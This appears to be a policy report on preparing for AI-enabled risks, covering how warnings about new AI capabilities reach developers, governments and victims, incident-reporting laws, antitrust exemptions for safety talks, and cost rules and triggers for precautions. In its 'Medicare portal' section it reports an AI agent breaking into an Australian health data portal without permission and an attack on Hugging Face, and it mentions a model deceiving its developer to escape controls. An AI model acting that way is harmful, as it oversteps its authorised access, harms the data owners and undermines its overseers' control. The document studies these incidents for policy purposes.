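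Deciding how fast to switch is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Britain still wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. A US executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest, but NIST now plans a faster timetable.

The companies that know the details are moving years ahead of the official deadlines. This is some evidence that others should hurry, but it isn't conclusive, because AI companies have newer systems than most banks and are more attractive targets for foreign spies. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch will cost more and may take important systems down. A bank should probably start its list now, switch its internet connections and longest-lived secrets first, and test each change as carefully as it would have before the warning.

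The vague government warnings confused hospitals without hiding everything from experts. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Meanwhile, specialists tried to work out the secret from the official advice. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Attackers can make the same inference from that advice.

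### Who tells whom

Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats to them, and worrying capabilities. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Google learned of a trick that defeats its filters, it could tell OpenAI before criminals tried it on ChatGPT. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well this works. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models attackers can download, were not members.

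Two companies can also share warnings directly. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Such tests can reveal problems that a developer has missed in its own model, but they don't cover unreleased models unless the companies agree to share those too.

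State laws require developers to tell the government about some incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while California's reporting duty also covers smaller developers of frontier models.

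California defines a critical incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts if this materially increases such a risk. Discovering a weakness in cryptography is a new capability and fits none of these categories, so Anthropic and OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under this part of the law.

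A separate US clearing house called Gold Eagle is meant to get reports of software flaws to the people who must fix them. It could save them a lot of work by removing duplicate reports, which will become more common if several developers scan the same code. But someone still has to write each patch, and a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for spies. Gold Eagle is also poorly suited to handling weak cryptography, because thousands of products may use the same algorithm and no single company can repair it.

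| Channel | Who tells whom | What they share | Who may not hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers tell each other | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Other developers, governments and likely victims |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers tell a state government | Critical safety incidents | Foreign governments and the organisation attacked |
| Gold Eagle | Finders of flaws tell those who can fix them | Software flaws | Users, until a patch exists |

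### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, at least 63 days later, which is 21 times New York's three-day limit. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

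A warning like this can stall inside the developer, before anyone realises what the agent has done. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reporting deadlines don't help at this stage, because they start only when the company knows something has happened. Monitoring helps if the staff who see an alarm also know they must look for a victim outside the company.

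The warning can stall again when the company decides how serious the incident is. A breach with minor effects almost certainly falls outside California's definition unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way. If the breach fell outside the definition, the 15 days would never have started. New York's shorter deadline also wouldn't apply to an incident that isn't serious enough to count.

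Even a prompt report might not have reached the Australian government. California's law directs reports to an office in Sacramento, which may pass them to US federal officials but has no duty to tell Australia. Data protection laws don't solve this, because they usually make the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, and the portal's operators hadn't noticed this one.

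After that, the Australian government would have to pass the warning to the technical staff who run the portal. They need details that a general apology to a minister would not contain: the time of the break-in, the accounts and addresses the agent used, and a list of what it copied. With these they can search their records, close the route the agent took and find out whether anyone else used it.

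OpenAI's rivals should hear about the incident too, since their agents might do the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum could tell its members what the agent's task was and which control failed, without naming the portal. Each member could then search its own records for similar behaviour.

The simplest remedy would be to require developers to tell victims directly. A developer that confirms its model has entered someone's system without permission could have 72 hours to inform the owner, however small the damage. If it can't find the right person, it could call the national cyber agency, which would need someone on duty at all times. This would produce some trivial reports, but far fewer than if companies had to report every suspicious action by an agent.

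### What a warning gives away

A warning can help attackers as well as defenders. When several developers' models can find the same flaw, a hint about where to look may be enough for someone with one of those models to find it. Anthropic has varied its disclosures according to this danger. In July it published details of two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), affected no systems in use. It showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. It is withholding the methods behind the December findings, which affect algorithms in use.

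This is a sensible pattern, but it leaves the public dependent on the judgement of a few insiders, because independent cryptographers can't check a method they haven't seen. A better version would set a date for publication, as researchers often do with software flaws, and let a small group from several countries review the findings until then. The delay would have to be much longer than the usual 90 days, because replacing cryptography takes years.

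Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A report on how an agent escaped may reveal how the company trains and tests its models, and a rival that learns about a broken safeguard could use that knowledge to win customers. Confidential reporting reduces this problem. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. An annual summary can show how often incidents happen, but it comes too late to stop an attack.

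Governments may use a warning for their own purposes. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. Soghoian notes that the US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Telling NIST and an allied agency at the same time would make it harder for any one agency to keep the warning secret.

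A government that responds to a warning by restricting research could discourage future warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the rules might also give the government a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), companies and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. Limiting what the public can do with a model is easier to defend than limiting research into weaknesses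 that a foreign developer may find anyway.

### Should safety talks be exempt from antitrust law?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices or limit what they sell. A company runs little legal risk by telling a rival how someone got past its safeguards, but agreeing with that rival to delay a model is much riskier. Sharing warnings and coordinating releases can be hard to separate in practice, because engineers who discuss a model's dangerous capability will naturally ask each other whether they still plan to release the model.

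In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers alleged the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

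The lawsuit illustrates the best argument for an exemption, which is that customers can still sue even if the government promises not to prosecute. American law gives them three times their losses if they win, so lawyers may spend days checking a message that a rival needs within hours. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2015, when it passed a law that protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged technical signs of cyberattacks, though the law had an expiry date.

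An antitrust exemption would matter even more if several developers wanted to agree on a safeguard or a pause. Informal encouragement from officials might not protect them. In 1940, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had co-operated to raise prices.

Opponents of an exemption can point out that the companies already share a great deal. They signed the forum's agreement, tested each other's models and issued the cryptography warning without a new law. Courts also normally consider the benefits of an information exchange before condemning it. A broad exemption could let the largest companies present an agreement to delay products, or to shut out a cheaper rival, as a safety measure. Customers would find this hard to challenge because the evidence would be confidential.

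In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about rival developers sharing warnings for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The US antitrust agencies could issue guidance quickly because they have a precedent, a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. They could issue a similar statement on sharing information about safeguard failures, dangerous capabilities and incidents, while telling companies not to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

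That seems right for warnings, but guidance wouldn't settle whether rivals may agree to pause. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for those agreements that requires a government official to attend the talks, requires a record of them, and expires after a few months unless officials renew it. The companies would get legal protection when they most need it, and a court could later use the record to check whether they had discussed anything besides a pause.

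### Small firms and local police

Large companies hear most warnings first. Eight of them, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the US government's call on cryptography the day it came out, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). Small firms mostly depend on public statements. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Such a letter can persuade a hospital board to approve a budget, but it doesn't give technicians the details they need to fix specific machines.

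Many industries have centres where members exchange technical warnings. A dental practice or village water company may not belong to one, and may have nobody who could use the warnings. The American centre for state and local governments began charging for membership in 2025 after losing federal funding, which made it less useful to the governments with the least money.

For these organisations, the warning usually has to reach their suppliers instead. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new cryptography without doing anything, and that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. So a small firm mainly needs to ask its suppliers when they will switch.

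AI companies already refer individual users to local police, but detectives also need to know when a new capability changes a type of crime. A national police agency could send every force a one-page notice describing the new method and the evidence it leaves, with the name of someone to call. The notice wouldn't need to name the model, since by then criminals could probably choose among several.

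## How can an organisation tell whether a precaution is worth its cost?

An organisation can compare what a precaution costs each year with the loss it prevents in an average year. It can then repeat the calculation with higher and lower guesses to see whether the decision depends on forecasts about AI. The method works well for ordinary losses that the organisation bears itself, but poorly for rare catastrophes and for damage that falls on other people.

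### The cost rule

A precaution is worth its cost when p × L × r > c, where p is the yearly chance of the harm, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and c is the precaution's yearly cost. For a one-off purchase, c is the price divided by the number of years the purchase will last. The cost should also include side effects, such as outages from hurried patching.

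Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank could lose $50 million in a cyberattack. A monitoring service would cost it $400,000 a year.

| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of the attack | Share of the risk removed | Yearly benefit | Worth $400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new AI models | 2% | 30% | $300,000 | No |
| AI doubles the chance | 4% | 30% | $600,000 | Yes |
| AI doubles the chance, and faster attacks weaken the service | 4% | 10% | $200,000 | No |

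In the last case, the danger has grown but the service is worth less, perhaps because attackers now finish before an analyst looks at the alarm. The bank should spend the money on something else. If backups at the same price cut the loss from an attack by a quarter, they would be worth $500,000 a year, however quickly the attackers got in. A mathematical model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports this kind of switch, since a better response in the model can improve security even when break-ins stay as frequent.

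The bank can find the break-even chance of an attack by dividing the cost by L × r. For the service at full strength, this is 2.7% a year, or about one attack every 37 years. Managers don't need an exact figure for the true chance, only a judgement of whether it is above or below that.

Precautions also overlap, so the bank will overspend if it values each one as if it were the only one. If it has already removed 30% of a 4% risk, a second measure of the same strength removes only 30% of the remaining 70%. That makes the second measure worth $420,000 a year, not $600,000, and a third would be worth $294,000.

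An organisation can roughly check its total security spending against a limit that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. They showed, under broad assumptions, that the best security budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The best budget is often far smaller, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. With a 4% chance of losing $50 million, the limit is about $740,000 a year. Two $400,000 measures would exceed it, and the second passes the cost rule by only $20,000, so the bank should check its estimates before buying both.

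The ceiling isn't a firm limit, though. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out attackers who respond to the defences. When attackers invest in getting round the defences, the best amount to spend on security goes up. A bank that cancels a weakened monitoring service therefore shouldn't assume it can also cut its security budget.

### When to start

A precaution that passes the cost rule can still come too late. If a change takes 18 months and the preparation window is six months, the organisation has to start a year before the capability appears in any model. For cyberattacks, the window has recently been four to seven months. The National Cyber Security Centre (2022) warned well before these models existed that organisations are unlikely to make widespread system changes quickly when the threat changes.

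So the bank has to act on a forecast, but it doesn't have to be sure. In the example, the monitoring service gains the bank $200,000 a year if AI has doubled the risk and wastes $100,000 a year if it hasn't. Starting early is better if the bank thinks the chance of doubling is more than one in three. This assumes the service keeps its full effect.

Organisations also tend to underestimate how long a change will take. In 2012, for example, the managers of the plan for protecting London from tidal floods allowed five years to plan higher defences downstream of the Thames Barrier. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* raised that to 10 to 15 years. It also brought forward the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier, from 2050 to 2040, although the new defence doesn't have to work until 2070.

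A bank can shorten its lead time by choosing a supplier, designing the change and getting the board's approval in advance. If these steps take eight of the 18 months, a bank that completes them now will need only ten months later, and it will have spent little if the danger never comes.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an event that an organisation has agreed will start a particular action. AI developers already use capability thresholds as triggers, and *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that this lets a developer avoid paying for protections its present models don't need. Banks, hospitals and DNA suppliers can set triggers for their own precautions.

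Flood planners have thought carefully about what makes a good trigger. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe the approach behind the Dutch plan for rising seas. Planners take the date when the present defences would fail, subtract the lead time, and look for a signal that comes before then. The signal has to be measurable, early enough to act on, and unlikely to give false alarms or miss real changes. The people who must act also have to find it convincing, and it has to fit the way their institution makes decisions.

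The following triggers would suit a bank facing AI-enabled cyberattacks:

| Trigger | What it should set off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One developer reports the capability in a restricted model | Redo the cost rule; get designs, prices and approval for slow changes | The developer may have overrated its model |
| A second developer reaches the same level | Start every change that takes less than the preparation window | Too late for an 18-month project |
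| A developer releases an open-weight model at that level | Disconnect or isolate whatever is still unprotected; put more staff on call | The preparation window is over |
| Investigators confirm an attack on a similar organisation | Search for signs of the same attack; rehearse recovery that week | Somebody has already suffered the harm |

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signs of a changing environment, such as sea level, from signs of failing performance, such as flood damage. Signs of a changing environment usually come earlier but are less convincing. Tests of AI models are signs of this first kind, and confirmed attacks are signs of the second. A bank that waits for an attack will easily persuade its board that a precaution is needed, but it will have lost most of the time it had to prepare.

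A second developer reaching the capability is a useful trigger for precautions because it shows that the capability doesn't depend on one company's methods or restraint. In April 2026 the second developer followed only 16 days after the first, so waiting for it added little delay. Waiting for official confirmation of an open-weight release would have taken longer, since AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after people could download the model. For open-weight models, the release itself, together with the developer's own scores, is a better trigger.

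All four triggers probably come too late for the slowest preparations, such as a medical stockpile.

### False alarms and tired staff

Suppose putting a bank on heightened alert costs $40,000 in overtime and postponed work, and prevents $200,000 of expected losses when the danger is real. The alert is worth its cost if more than one alarm in five is real. If false alarms make staff respond half as well, the alert prevents only $100,000 of losses when the danger is real, so more than two alarms in five must be real.

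A trigger should therefore be rare. A good trigger would be a model that completes a kind of attack no earlier model could, particularly an attack the bank's present defences wouldn't stop. "Any new frontier model" would occur too often, since OpenAI and Anthropic between them released major models in April, June, July, September and November 2026.

Long alerts also create dangers of their own. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the National Cyber Security Centre (2022) warned that long periods of intense pressure on security teams can cause burnout, leading to unsafe behaviour and mistakes. Its guidance, summarised in Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during extended cyber threat*, separates an acute phase, when staff strengthen the defences, from a longer phase, when they maintain them. The Centre thinks the threat may fall again, but probably not to its old level.

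That is even more likely with AI, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. An alert should have a set end date a few weeks away, when managers decide which measures to make permanent and whom to hire for them. Otherwise the bank ends up relying on overtime to staff its normal security.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is little help when nobody can estimate the chance of harm. Before the laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely a large human-caused disease outbreak was in 2028. A quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Almost any precaution would pass the rule at 1% and fail it at 0.005%. The estimates moved noticeably closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers, so better evidence helps.

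In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, so even though the survey was large, a bank shouldn't use them to calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost.

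Past attacks are an uncertain guide too, because attackers choose their targets. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's cyber agency, said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in a year, and that around three-quarters probably involved states. A water company that no state has attacked can't conclude that the chance of an attack is low, because it may become a target when a political dispute gets worse.

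The rule also gives the wrong answer when the loss falls on others. Suppose the bank in the example has only $30 million of its own capital. It can't lose more than that, so at a 4% risk the monitoring service is worth $360,000 to the bank's owners and fails the test. Customers, other banks or taxpayers would bear the other $20 million, and if the bank counted that loss, the service would pass. Saeri and colleagues' experts saw a similar mismatch across AI risks generally, judging AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, but AI developers and governments the most responsible for acting.

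An average loss also does not show the risk of several firms failing together. Ten banks, each with a 4% chance of losing $50 million in a year, lose $20 million a year on average, whether or not their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, even five in the same year are very unlikely. If all ten banks depend on one supplier, there may be a 4% chance that they all fail at once. Each would then lose well over $50 million, because no healthy bank could take over their payments and every specialist would already be busy. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a similar effect after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

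### Measures worth taking anyway

Some precautions pass the cost rule even with the lowest plausible numbers. An organisation can buy these without settling any argument about AI.

GovAI, for example, has estimated the risk from lone attackers who start an epidemic. Without further AI help, its central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. With AI that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, the central estimate rises to 14,000. GovAI values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

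Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of this risk. Without AI help, it is worth about $120 million a year to society at the bottom of the range and $1.7 billion at the central estimate. With AI help, the central estimate rises to nearly $12 billion. A programme that costs $100 million a year is therefore worth its cost in every case, and a government should simply start it. One that costs $2 billion is comfortably worth its cost only if AI provides the help that GovAI describes, so a government needs a trigger or a good forecast before starting it.

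Most organisations can sort their own list in the same way. For a bank, tested backups, a complete list of its systems and the removal of unused internet services are probably worth their cost even at the old level of risk, because ordinary criminals already exploit banks that lack them. Respirator fitting and isolation practice are probably worth it for a hospital too. A patching team that works through the night, or the early replacement of a core accounting system, may be worth the money only if attacks become faster and more frequent. Recovery measures deserve some preference because they also help against attacks that nobody predicted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names unknown incidents as the main difficulty in preparing for AI harms.

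### Measuring what a precaution achieves

Organisations often know less about r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes, than about the other numbers in the rule. Bengio and colleagues found efforts to build resilience against AI risks "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against AI-enabled harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may become committed to measures that don't work.

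Researchers have begun to measure readiness, though so far mostly by counting resources. Gandhi and colleagues group their country indicators under three headings. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* is the ability to respond immediately, which depends partly on the number of security specialists. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term changes, such as training more specialists.

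The results describe a single point in time, and some of the indicators are crude. For example, one could estimate the number of security specialists by counting a country's users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found a health security index with usable detail but no equivalent for cyber security. Even so, a hospital could use such figures to judge how much outside help it would get in a national emergency. If the country has few specialists, the hospital should plan to recover largely on its own.

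*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. These documents show what a company offers its customers, which may differ from what happens in a failure. Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword used to pass responsibility to the people who have to adjust. For example, an AI developer could praise its customers' resilience while weakening its own safeguards.

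An organisation can get better evidence from its own rehearsals. Suppose a hospital practises restoring its patient records from backups and takes nine days. It then buys a better system, repeats the exercise and takes three. If each day without records costs $2 million, the new system saves $12 million per attack, or an average of $480,000 a year if there is a 4% chance of an attack each year. The 4% is still a guess, but the hospital has measured the six days saved and can repeat the exercise every year to check that the system still works.
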